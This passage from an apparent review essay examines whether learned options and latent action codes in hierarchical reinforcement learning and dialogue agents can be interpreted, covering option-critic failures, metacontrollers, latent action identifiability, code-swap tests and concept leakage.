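Extra options helped just as much when none of them lasted longer than a step, so the improvement can't have come from longer plans.

Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how each option learns. The original settings multiply every estimated advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities of actions. If four actions start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of one from 25% to over 70%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The option then almost never tries the other actions, so an early mistake becomes permanent. This failure, which Liu and Jing call policy necrosis, affected about 60% of states in a typical option, however many options there were. But the chance that every option had failed in the same state fell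 from 59% to 4% as the number of options grew.

The right-hand column shows results for options that also tried random actions during training. A single option then nearly solved the task, and adding more made the agent slower.

The eight options in the original agent therefore mostly learn the same job. If the agent switches from option 3 to option 5 near a doorway, the reason may be that option 3 never learned a useful move there, but an engineer might think that a new stage of the journey has begun.

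Liu and Jing's conclusion that the learned stopping rule contributes nothing is slightly too strong. In the original version of the task, where only reaching the goal earns a reward, the rule reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. Their experiments with neural networks showed no consistent effect. Still, the results in the table show that performance can improve with the number of options even if the options don't stand for stages of the task.

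### Paying for switches and rewarding differences

Bacon and colleagues had already noticed that their options shrank, and they added 0.01 to the difference in the stopping rule. Harb and colleagues developed this into a deliberation cost, η, which the agent pays whenever it switches:

−∇β_o(s′) · (Q(s′,o) − V(s′) + η)

Suppose continuing is worth 0.795 and the best option is worth 0.800. Without the cost, the difference is −0.005, so the option becomes more likely to stop. Adding a cost of 0.01 raises the difference to +0.005, and the option becomes more likely to continue.

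Harb and colleagues say that the deliberation cost makes options more interpretable. Their evidence comes from Amidar, a maze-like game in which the player covers as much ground as possible while avoiding enemies. When they coloured the agent's path by option, the colour kept changing from step to step without the cost. With the cost, the agent kept the same option for long stretches and ended it mainly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

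Those options are easier to follow, but Harb and colleagues didn't name them or check whether an option did the same thing in another part of the maze. The length of the options also depends on the penalty η, which the designers set. If doubling η makes the agent hold its options for longer in the same maze, the structure of the task alone can't determine where they end. The penalty had an erratic effect on the score. In Amidar, scores ranged from 285 to 880 with a penalty, compared with 512 without one.

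Other remedies try to make options differ from each other. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* adds a reward for options that behave differently, and its main reported benefit is better exploration. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) instead rewards options for ending in different places. It maximises

H(end | start) − H(end | start, option)

where "start" and "end" are the states in which the option begins and stops. This difference is how much knowing the option helps to predict where the agent will end up. It comes closer to what an engineer needs, because it ties each option to a result, as Yarats and Lewis did with their negotiation codes. However, an option that always ends in the left half of a room and another that always ends in the right half would score well even if the task had nothing to do with halves of rooms.

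*Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018) shows that such remedies can be sensitive to their settings. It penalises overlap between the policies of options learned from demonstrations. The median option lasted one step at a penalty weight of 0.01, six steps at 0.5, and one step again at 0.7. The six-step options also had the highest error, 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the one-step options at a weight of 0.7. Options that are distinct and last longer are easier to study, but researchers still have to work out what each one does.

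### Where the benefit of hierarchy comes from

Hierarchical agents sometimes solve tasks that ordinary agents can't, which also seems to suggest that their high-level actions have captured something about the task. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested where this advantage comes from, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze or push blocks. Ordinary agents made almost no progress on these tasks.

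High-level actions could help an agent because they last longer or because they are more meaningful. Either property could help the agent learn from experience or explore, which gives four possible explanations.

Nachum and colleagues first varied how long a high-level action lasted, which was normally ten steps in their best hierarchical agent. They changed this duration separately for learning and for collecting experience. Any duration longer than one step was enough for learning. Longer actions tended to help with collecting experience on three of the four tasks, but even when the agent collected experience with one-step actions, it often made progress that ordinary agents didn't.

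Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent, one without a hierarchy, on the experience a hierarchical agent had collected. This "shadow" agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except the maze, as long as its training added up rewards over several steps. Most of the hierarchical agent's advantage therefore came from finding useful experience. They also designed two exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, and ordinary agents that used them became competitive with hierarchical ones.

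So a high score is poor evidence that options describe the task. A robot pushed in the same random direction for ten steps will travel further than one pushed in a new random direction at every step, even though the pushes have no meaning. Meaningful actions may still help with exploration, since a robot that walks to random places will see more of its surroundings than one that moves its joints at random. The goal-based agents in these experiments had such actions because the researchers defined each high-level action as a position for the robot to reach. The study also covers only four tasks, and its high-level actions had a fixed length.

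### Controllers inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate, then found options in its internal activations, and used reward only at the end.

Kobayashi and colleagues used two tasks in which an agent has to visit coloured cells in a certain order. One takes place on a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours, and each subgoal is a pair of colours to visit one after the other. In the other, the agent controls the eight joints of the ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and each subgoal is one of four colours. The researchers recorded expert agents and trained a sequence model to predict each next action from what the agent had observed. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoals.

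To test whether the model had learned the subgoals anyway, they trained linear classifiers to read the current subgoal from its activations in the grid task. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the model, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. An accuracy of 50% is better than it sounds, because an agent's first few steps may be the same whether it is heading towards red or green. The classifiers became more confident in the right subgoal as the agent moved.

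They then tried to control the model through these activations. A controller is a table of weights, U, that changes the activation vector e at one layer:

e ← e + U·e

One controller was trained for each subgoal, with the true subgoals as labels. Switching the controllers on in the right order led the model through sequences of subgoals that were longer than those in training and in new orders. This worked best when the controllers acted near the middle of the model.

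A second network, the metacontroller, has to find such controllers without labels. At each step:

1. An encoder proposes a code, z̃_t, a vector of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian.
2. A gate computes a number β_t between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β_t·z̃_t + (1 − β_t)·z_{t−1}.
4. A decoder turns z_t into a controller, which changes the model's activations.

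The old code stays active while β_t is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β_t is near 1. The gate therefore acts as an option's termination condition.

Training minimises the sum over all steps of

−log p(a_t | o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + α · KL(q(z̃_t) ‖ N(0,I))

where o stands for observations and q(z̃_t) is the encoder's Gaussian. The left-hand term is small when the controlled model predicts the expert's actions well. The right-hand term charges for each proposal that differs from a standard Gaussian. While the gate is closed, the model doesn't use the proposals, so the encoder can leave them at the standard Gaussian for free. An informative new code has a price, and paying it is most worthwhile when the expert has just changed its subgoal.

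The encoder takes the whole recording as input, including where the expert ended up, because the subgoal often can't be inferred from the first steps alone. The gate uses only the past, so it can also work in live use. The sequence model stays frozen throughout.

### How closely they matched the known subgoals

Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the gate's value against the true subgoals. The gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed, although the objective didn't require it to be either open or closed. They call the match "essentially perfect", but their evidence is three sample recordings for each task and a manual check of which trained versions switched at the right times. Since they knew exactly when each subgoal changed, they could have reported how many switches fell within a few steps of a change.

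The match also required certain values of α and a sequence model that stayed frozen during training. Training the model and the metacontroller together minimised the same objective, but most values of α then produced a single switch at the start, so one code covered the whole journey.

To test what the codes meant, they let the ant move under randomly drawn codes and noted which code was active when it reached a colour. They then put that code into the metacontroller in other situations and measured how often the ant reached that colour.

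| Situation | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| New layout, with the code inserted partway through | 23% | 36% |
| A colour that never came next in the training data | 10% | 24% |

The HDNO study had no such swap. Here, the code shifts the ant's path towards the colour it is named after, even in layouts and orders that the code didn't come from. But the ant still missed the colour in 64% of attempts in new layouts, so the "go to blue" code influences where the ant goes without reliably determining it. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy sampling, so some may not have meant what their names suggested. The frozen model is also a bypass, because it can see everything the ant has observed and may carry on towards another colour despite the code.

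Because these subgoals were part of the instructions that the expert agents followed, researchers can check when a switch should occur, which colour a code should lead to, and whether the code keeps its meaning when the subgoals come in an order that never occurred in training. Dialogue data doesn't allow these tests because dialogue-act labels are people's judgements.

However, Kobayashi and colleagues built the tasks out of separate subgoals with sharp boundaries, so there was a right answer to find. The metacontroller also found better codes when the demonstrations were closer to optimal. A conversation between a clerk and a tourist provides neither sharply separated subgoals nor near-optimal demonstrations.

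### Reinforcement learning over the controllers

To train the agent with reward, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a policy that picks a code based on the activations so far. They rounded the gate to fully open or fully closed and froze everything except the policy. Each code stays in force until the gate opens again, so an ant that needs hundreds of joint movements to visit four colours may need only about four decisions.

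Reward can change which codes the agent uses but not what each code does, as with LaRL's frozen generator. The stopping rule is frozen too, so reward can't shrink these options to single steps as it does in the option-critic.

The agent received a reward only if it completed the whole sequence. On the grid, the test sequence had 12 colours, twice as many as the training sequences. For the ant, none of the moves from one colour to the next had occurred in training. A model that explored by varying single actions had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and it learned nothing. With the metacontroller's codes, the agent reached a high success rate on both tasks.

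Three other versions failed to learn within a million episodes. One used a metacontroller trained together with the model, and another used CompILE, an earlier method for dividing demonstrations into segments. In the third, the gate was always open, so the policy had to pick a new code at every step. This version succeeded fairly often at first, which suggests that the codes themselves helped it explore, but it couldn't learn from its successes. Learning here therefore required options that last for many steps, whereas the agents in Liu and Jing's experiment did just as well without them.

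We learn less from these experiments about why the agent chooses a particular colour. The policy is a neural network that learned a single fixed sequence for each task. The agent heads for blue because blue comes next in the sequence that earns the reward, but we know this from the task and not from anything in the network.

### Options with readable conditions

Some designers make the choice of option readable from the start by using symbolic options, whose starting conditions and effects are stated in terms a person can read. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALAR, in which a language model proposes skills in this form and a planner puts them in order. If making a pickaxe requires wood, the planner has the agent collect wood first, and that requirement explains the choice.

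The system that Emunds and colleagues built, NEXUS, uses rules to choose between skills. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. In Seaquest, where the player should rescue divers and bring them to the surface, one version follows these rules:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
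4. Otherwise, fight.

If the submarine surfaces because its oxygen is low, an engineer can find the condition that triggered the choice. This explanation is faithful because the rule made the choice. But each skill is a neural network trained with its own reward, so the name "surface" describes what the designers rewarded, not how the submarine gets there. The agent also reapplies the rules at every step, so choosing a skill doesn't commit it to a plan.

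Emunds and colleagues counted the rules and checks an engineer would have to read. NEXUS has four rules and needs an average of three checks per decision, while NUDGE, an earlier system with readable rules for individual actions, has 16 rules and needs an average of 23.56 checks. The comparison overstates NEXUS's advantage because NUDGE's rules also cover when to fire and which way to turn, which NEXUS leaves to its networks. The averages also assume that every path through the rules is equally common. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their counts exclude the skills, and they leave a user study to future work.

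GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for the Atari games from their manuals, and the researchers then set thresholds, reordered priorities and simplified the rewards by hand. The reasons are on record because people put them there, as with DiactTOD's handwritten rules. But somebody has to know the useful subgoals in advance, which the option-critic was meant to make unnecessary.

Using rules didn't reduce NEXUS's performance in Seaquest. The table compares its three versions with PQN, an ordinary neural agent. The right-hand column shows results for a game without enemies, which none of the agents had seen in training.

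| Agent | Score | Divers rescued | Score without enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 |
| NEXUS, network chooses the skill | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 |
| NEXUS, rules choose the skill | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 |
| NEXUS, rules and network choose together | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 |

All three versions of NEXUS train their skills with the same kind of reward, so the large differences in the right-hand column probably come from how they choose between skills. When there are no enemies, the rule about fighting a nearby enemy never applies, and the submarine goes after divers. The rules were less robust in Kangaroo, another Atari game, where removing the threats reduced the rule-based agent's progress through the level from 83.8% to 52.0%.

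In the version that combines rules with a network, the rules determine only which skills are allowed, and the network selects one of them. The agent chose to surface in 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. For the other 30%, an engineer can read from the rules why surfacing was allowed, but not why the submarine stayed underwater.

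## When the true action can be recovered from observation

Kobayashi and colleagues could check their codes against the true subgoals because they had built those subgoals into the task. Latent action models allow a similar check for single actions. These models learn from recordings that omit the agent's actions, such as videos of a robot arm without the commands that moved it. Researchers can withhold the commands during training and compare them with the model's codes afterwards.

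A latent action model has two networks. A recognition network reads two successive observations, o and o′, and assigns a code z to what happened between them. A forward model, f, then predicts o′ from o and z. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared error:

E‖o′ − f(o, z)‖²

If the arm could go left or right, the forward model can't predict the direction from the first frame alone, so the code has to supply it. An agent can then learn to imitate the codes, and a small set of recordings with commands is enough to learn the translation from codes to commands. Much of the work below builds on LAPO, a method of this kind that Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023.

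Training only rewards good predictions of the next frame, so the codes may not match the real actions. The actions are identifiable if, given unlimited data, every solution with the lowest possible error recovers them, though the numbering of the codes may differ.

### Three requirements and a theorem

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, sets three requirements for a code:

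- Determinism: the same action in the same state always gets the same code.
- Disentanglement: the code depends only on the action, not on the state.
- Informativeness: different actions get different codes.

A model can predict perfectly without disentanglement. In Lachapelle's example, code 1 means "left" and code 2 means "right" in one state, and the meanings are swapped in another. The forward model can decode both because it sees the state, but an engineer who sees only code 1 in the log can't tell which way the arm went. LAED's sentence codes were likewise meant to keep the same meaning in every context.

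Lachapelle assumes that there is a fixed number of possible actions, and that the current observation and the action together determine the next observation, with no element of chance. The training objective also includes a penalty for uncertainty about the code:

E[ Σ_z q(z|o,o′) · ‖o′ − f(o,z)‖² + β · H(q(·|o,o′)) ]

Here q(z|o,o′) is the probability the recognition network assigns to each code, and H is the entropy of those probabilities. The theorem requires at least as many codes as actions, plus the assumptions in the table. Each row adds to the ones above it.

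| Assumption | What it means for the robot arm | Requirement it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity and distinct effects | A slightly different starting position only slightly changes where an action leads, and two actions from the same position never lead to the same place | Determinism |
| Connected states | The positions from which the demonstrator moves left form a single unbroken region, and so do those for every other action | Disentanglement |
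| Overlap | For any two actions, there is a position from which the demonstrator might take either | Informativeness |

Given continuity and distinct effects, a solution exists with no prediction error and no uncertainty, so every best solution must give each code a probability of 0 or 1. The theorem also requires these probabilities to change continuously with the observations, so they can't jump from 0 to 1. The code must therefore stay the same as the starting position moves across an unbroken region while the action stays "left". Left and right must have different codes, because otherwise the forward model would have to predict two different frames from the same input wherever both occur, and its error could not be zero.

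The assumption that states are connected is the hardest to accept for real recordings. The states in videos from two kitchens with different robots may form two separate regions, and the theorem then allows "left" to have one code in the first kitchen and another in the second. *Olaf-World* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing methods, that training on isolated clips doesn't by itself keep a latent's meaning the same across environments.

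### Two ways to predict well without the action

If nothing limits what the latent can hold, the recognition network can copy the next observation into it, and the forward model can output that copy with zero error. Such a latent contains everything that happened, but it doesn't separate the action from the rest of the image. A small set of discrete codes can't hold a whole image, and Lachapelle offers the theorem as an explanation of why discrete codes work well in practice.

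The forward model can also ignore the code. If the demonstrator always moves left from a given position, the forward model can learn to predict this move from the observation alone, and the recognition network can assign code 1 to everything. The code then carries no information, as in LAED's posterior collapse, but here it happens because the demonstrator is predictable.

The overlap assumption rules out most such cases. But a demonstrator who always moves left on one half of the table and right on the other still satisfies it if the two halves touch. The theorem covers only continuous forward models, which excludes a model that ignores the code here, because its predictions would have to jump at the border. A neural network can come very close to such a jump, however, so in practice the continuity requirement does little to prevent it from ignoring the code.

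In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model with linear networks and a demonstrator whose actions are partly predictable from the observation and partly random. The forward model can learn the predictable part without the latent, so the latent only has to encode the random part. In their simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less the latent revealed about the action.

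This is a problem for explanation because expert demonstrators are usually the most predictable, and the latent encodes an action most weakly when it follows clearly from the situation. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding recordings of more exploratory behaviour.

### One even split, several explanations

Lachapelle's theorem doesn't account for chance, which creates a further problem. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that occasionally changes channels. The video doesn't show whether somebody is using a remote control or the television is broken and changes channels by itself.

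Schur's counterexample makes this precise with two outcomes that each occur half the time. In the television example, the channel changes half the time and otherwise stays the same, and at least two explanations fit these observations.

| Account | Channel changes after action 1 | Channel changes after action 2 | Share of each action | Channel changes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure actions | Always | Never | 1/2 | 1/2 |
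| Mixed actions | 3/4 of the time | 1/4 of the time | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second account, the total is ½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼ = ½. Both accounts predict the same recordings, so more recordings can't show which one is right. Action 1 always causes a change in one account but only makes a change more likely in the other. Renumbering the actions doesn't turn one account into the other.

### How different demonstrators can settle it

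Schur's solution is to record who was watching. If e is the viewer, the probability of the next observation is

p(o′|o,e) = Σ_a p(o′|o,a) · π_e(a|o)

where π_e(a|o) is how often that viewer takes action a. The effects of the actions are the same for everyone, and only the viewers' habits differ.

Suppose the channel changes 90% of the time when Anna is watching and 20% of the time when Ben is. The television can't be changing channels entirely by itself, or the viewer would make no difference. The account with mixed actions is also wrong, because no combination of 75% and 25% gives 90%. But two very different accounts remain:

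- The button always works and the channel never changes without it. Anna presses it 90% of the time and Ben 20%.
- Anna always presses the button, which works 90% of the time. Ben never presses it, and the channel changes by itself 20% of the time.

Schur picks the account in which the actions' effects differ least. It does this by minimising det(TᵀT), where each column of T holds the probabilities of the outcomes after one action. With two outcomes, this is the squared difference between the two actions' chances of changing the channel. It is 1 for the perfect button and (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 for the imperfect one, so Schur picks the imperfect button, under which Anna always presses and Ben never does.

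That is the right answer only if Anna and Ben really behave that way. Schur's theorem therefore requires the demonstrators to be "sufficiently scattered". This implies that for every action, in every situation, some demonstrator never takes it. With two actions, one person must always take the first and another must always take the second. If Anna presses a button that always works only 90% of the time, the method wrongly attributes her hesitation to a faulty remote.

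Several predictable demonstrators are ideal if they differ in the right way, although one alone is a problem. Their identity must also affect the outcome only through their actions. If Anna has an older television than Ben, the method may attribute the television's faults to her choices. The number of actions has to be known, and no action's effect can be a mixture of the other actions' effects. Even then, the method recovers the actions without their names, so somebody has to label a few examples to find out which one is "press".

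### Actions that look the same

Lachapelle's assumption of distinct effects often fails in video. In *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to squaring a number, where a result of 1 could have come from 1 or −1. Likewise, different movements can look identical on camera, and an action can have the same effect as something outside the agent's control. If a cup slides left, the robot may have pushed it or somebody may have tilted the table.

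Nam and colleagues also compared LAPO's latent vectors with vectors of the same size from their own model, which builds them out of small local movements. A policy predicted LAPO's vectors from the observation slightly more accurately, but a decoder recovered the real commands much more accurately from the other model's vectors. A policy's accuracy at predicting its latent is therefore poor evidence of what the latent means.

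In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that these latents represent outcomes, not commands. They tested this in a simulated task where a robot arm handles a cube. For 95% of the outcomes they sampled, they found at least two substantially different sequences of commands that produced the same outcome. They also took latents from one state and looked for commands that would produce the same result from another state. In 73% of cases their search found none, though a longer search might have found some.

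A latent in this task may therefore show that the cube ended up on the left, but not whether the arm lifted it gently or shoved it. Yarats and Lewis's negotiation codes represent a message's consequences, so they also merge different wordings that have the same effect. This is harmless if only the outcome matters, but if the reward also depends on how much force the arm uses, the latent leaves out part of what made one action better than another.

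Ki and colleagues also found that a point halfway between two achievable latents may not correspond to anything the arm can do, which is another reason to be careful with weighted mixtures like LDPP's dialogue strategies.

### What moving backgrounds do to a latent

In real videos, people walk past, cameras shake and the light changes. Zhang and colleagues showed that, with such changes present, their linear model performs principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, whether or not the agent caused the variation. If the latent can hold only one number and a passer-by changes the picture more than the robot arm does, the latent tracks the passer-by. Small random noise spread evenly over the image did little harm.

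In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid. When they added moving background videos, colour changes and camera shake, LAPO did worse than imitating the few recordings that had action labels. Several changes to LAPO's design made the real action eight times easier to read from the latent, but the resulting agent was only about twice as good.

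In one of those changes, Nikulin and colleagues enlarged the latent vector from 128 numbers to 8,192 so that it could hold nearly everything that changed in the scene. They measured its quality with a linear probe, a simple model trained to read the action from the vector. They note that a probe can show that the latent contains the action, but not that it leaves out everything else. Even when the probe can read the action, then, the label "move left" would describe only a small part of what such a vector holds.

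Using action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the latents raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the latent encode the action more than the noise.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, avoided action labels by using an image-segmentation model to find the agent's pixels and counting prediction errors only on those pixels. The table shows their results on the same four bodies. An error of 0 means a linear probe recovers the action perfectly, and an error of 1 is roughly what the probe would get by always guessing the average action. Returns are given as a fraction of the expert's return.

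| Training | Error, plain scene | Error, distractors | Return, plain scene | Return, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Errors counted on the agent only | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Some action labels | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Both remedies nearly remove the effect of distractors on the error, but the recordings alone were not enough to identify the action. In both cases, a person had to specify what counts as the action, either by labelling examples or by pointing out the agent in the video.

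*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) audits the latent vectors of DreamDojo, a model that learns from video, and shows how strongly the scene can shape them. When both frames were identical, so nothing had happened, the vector was still about half as long as for a typical action. Vectors for two different actions from the same recording had an average similarity of 0.283, compared with 0.132 for the same action in different recordings. Clustering these vectors to find out what they mean might well group them by scene, which is what Lubis and colleagues suspected of LaRL's codes.

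### Do the latents copy the next frame?

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved for a linear model that the best latents always carry information about the next frame that is unrelated to the action and that the forward model can't get elsewhere. They also tested LAPA, a model with discrete codes, on videos of a robot and edited versions that showed a different robot making the same movement. They gave the recognition network a first frame with the original robot and a second frame with the other one. The forward model received the same first frame and the resulting code, and produced a picture resembling the other robot.

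The code must have carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement. But the robot did change between those two frames, so we would expect a code for "what happened" to include that change. The test shows that the codes can hold such content, but not how much of it they hold in ordinary videos.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, got a more reassuring result with models trained on a large set of online videos. They spliced unrelated videos together and measured the prediction error at the cut. A model that copied the next frame would have had little error there, but the error at least doubled for every model they tested. Nikulin and colleagues saw no sign of copying either. The findings are compatible if latents can carry part of the next frame, such as a robot's appearance, but not a whole new scene.

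Both groups also had worse results with discrete codes, despite Lachapelle's argument for them. In Garrido and colleagues' experiments, continuous latents could represent a man walking into the room, while discrete ones produced something closer to a blob. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes a limited set of actions and no other source of change, and natural video meets neither assumption.

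Garrido and colleagues found that their latents encoded movement at a place in the picture. When they applied the latent for a man walking left to a video of two people, only the person nearest to where he had been in the frame started walking. The same latent could also make a flying ball move left. The latent has a fairly clear meaning, that something at this place moves left, but it doesn't identify who acted.

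### What this implies for dialogue codes

None of these studies covers dialogue, so what follows is an inference. A good prediction doesn't determine a code's meaning when the recognition network and the generator both see the context, as they do in CoLA and the Latent Intention Dialogue Model. Lachapelle's theorem offers little help there, because there may be no unbroken path of similar conversations from those about trains to those about hotels.

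Differences between clerks could in principle help identify their acts, as differences between viewers did for the television. But clerks also phrase things in their own ways, so a clerk's identity affects the words directly. This breaks Schur's condition, and a code might record who was typing. There may also be no single true act to recover, since most MultiWOZ turns contain several.

Even if we recover an action perfectly, we only learn what the agent did. Schur's method also recovers how often each demonstrator takes each action in a given situation, which comes a little closer to explaining the action. For example, it might show that a clerk asks for the day of travel whenever the user hasn't given one. An engineer could use that to predict her next question, but still wouldn't know whether she asks because the search requires a date or because she was instructed to. An agent that imitates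 her and then trains on reward may keep asking for a different reason, such as that asking raises its success score.

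## Testing whether a code drives behaviour and helps a person

An engineer can swap an artificial agent's latent code while keeping the conversation fixed. This comes close to an experiment that is impossible with a human clerk, which is to replay her conversation with a different intention in her head and see whether she still asks for the day of travel. If the agent's response hardly changes, the choice of code can't explain it.

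### Swapping the code

Let z be the code that the agent chose in context c, and let z′ be its replacement. The size of the effect is

Δ(c) = ½ Σ_x |p(x|z,c) − p(x|z′,c)|

where the sum runs over all possible responses x. Δ is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the two codes never lead to the same response. An engineer who cares about decisions more than wording can sort the responses by what they do, such as making a booking, and compare those probabilities instead.

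Suppose a booking agent has two codes and uses each in half of its conversations. The high-level policy picks code 7 once the user has given every necessary detail, and code 3 before that. The table shows how often the agent books.

| Conversations | Under code 7 | Under code 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with the code that the policy chose | 90% | 5% |
| Only those where the policy chose code 7, with the code that the engineer inserts | 90% | 85% |

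Code 7 predicts bookings well in the log but has little effect on them. Someone who predicted a booking under code 7 and none under code 3 would be right 92.5% of the time, and the homogeneity is 0.62. But when the engineer inserts code 3 into the conversations where the policy chose code 7, the probability of a booking falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, so Δ is 0.05. The code accounts for 5 points of the 85-point gap in the log. The other 80 come from the conversations, because the generator's input also shows that the user has given every detail. "It booked because it chose code 7" is a bad explanation, since the agent would probably have booked under code 3 too.

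Measuring an effect this small takes many responses. With 100 responses under each code, a five-point gap is about as large as its standard error, while with 1,000 it is more than three times as large.

A replacement code that the policy would never pick in that conversation may produce nonsense, as with LaRL's untried combinations of values, and Δ would then be misleadingly large. Codes that are reasonably probable under the policy in that conversation are safer.

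### Messages that the other agent ignores

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports the same gap between prediction and control in a game between two reinforcement-learning agents. Researchers who study emergent communication give agents a channel for symbols with no set meaning and test whether the agents develop a language.

In each round, both agents see two payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every pair of actions. One agent sends a symbol, the other sends one back, and then both act at the same time. Lowe and colleagues drew new payoffs for every round so that the agents couldn't settle on a fixed pair of actions. They tried games with two, four and eight actions per agent, and provided four, six and ten symbols. The agents learned from reward with REINFORCE, as LaRL does.

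They measured two things. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, calculated from a record of many rounds. Causal influence measures how much the message affects the agent that receives it. It takes one round at a time, goes through every message that the receiver could have got, and compares the resulting action probabilities:

Σ_m p(m) Σ_a p(a|m,o) · log[ p(a|m,o) / p(a|o) ]

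Here m is the message, a is the receiver's action, and o is everything else the receiver observes. The two kinds of measurement can give very different results. In the booking example, the mutual information between code and booking is 0.62 bits in the log, but only 0.004 bits if the engineer takes the conversations that contain every detail and inserts each code half the time.

| Actions per agent | Speaker consistency | With random messages delivered instead | With separate networks for messages and actions | Rounds where the message had almost no influence |
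|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The messages did contain information about the sender's next action. Agents that sent messages at random had a speaker consistency of at most 0.016. But the right-hand column shows that the receiver nearly always acted the same way whatever message it got. (Lowe and colleagues counted rounds within 2% of the lowest possible score. That score should be zero, but their published minimums are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, the logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, so the calculation seems to include a stray constant. On average, influence exceeded the minimum by just 0.022 with two actions, and by less in the larger games.)

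Higher reward didn't explain the agents' signalling either. In one experiment, Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived, throughout training, so the messages couldn't have helped anyone. Speaker consistency still stayed about the same, and so did the reward, which was 1.42 in the game with two actions, compared with 1.43 when messages arrived intact.

They traced the pattern to the design of the network. The outputs for messages and actions shared their earlier layers, which learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so anything computed from those layers will tend to vary with the action too. Even when the message output received no training of its own, speaker consistency was 0.17, 0.43 and 0.69 in the three games. The consistency almost disappeared when messages and actions came from separate networks.

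HDNO's latent and its generator also use the same context vector, so the latents could form groups that match the responses even if the layer that produces the latents had random weights.

Correlations can also miss a real effect. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always truthfully announces its next action to a partner, which then picks the best reply. The best reply depends on that round's payoffs, so over many rounds each announcement is followed by each reply equally often. A record of announcements and replies would show no relationship, although the partner relies on the announcement every time. Changing the announcement while keeping the payoffs fixed would reveal the effect.

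Switching off the messages between trained agents is a poor way to test whether communication helps them. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, such as a message of all zeros, even when the real messages contain nothing useful. They recommend comparing agents trained with the channel to agents trained without it. An engineer could test a dialogue agent's latent code the same way.

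### Codes that carry more than their name

Even if swapping a code changes the response, the code's name may not explain the change. Researchers have studied this problem closely in concept bottleneck models, whose middle layer represents concepts that people named in advance. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model first predicts a list of visible traits and then predicts the species from that list. People label the traits in the training data, so these models should be much easier to explain than an agent with unlabelled codes.

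But the middle layer usually represents each trait as a number, such as a probability of 0.83, and the exact number can contain information that the trait's name doesn't cover, which is known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) constructed an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every digit. Half of the digits were odd, so the true values of the concepts would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

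Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept stage first, without reference to whether digits were odd or even, so it had not learned to encode the answer in its outputs. They still contained that information, because a digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher probability of being a four. The second stage used such differences to tell the other digits apart.

High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, both with an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and the final task. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. Both models had already predicted the concepts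 correctly, so the replacement changed only the exact numbers, and the second model must have depended on those. The two models' settings differed only in how much weight training gave to predicting the concepts correctly.

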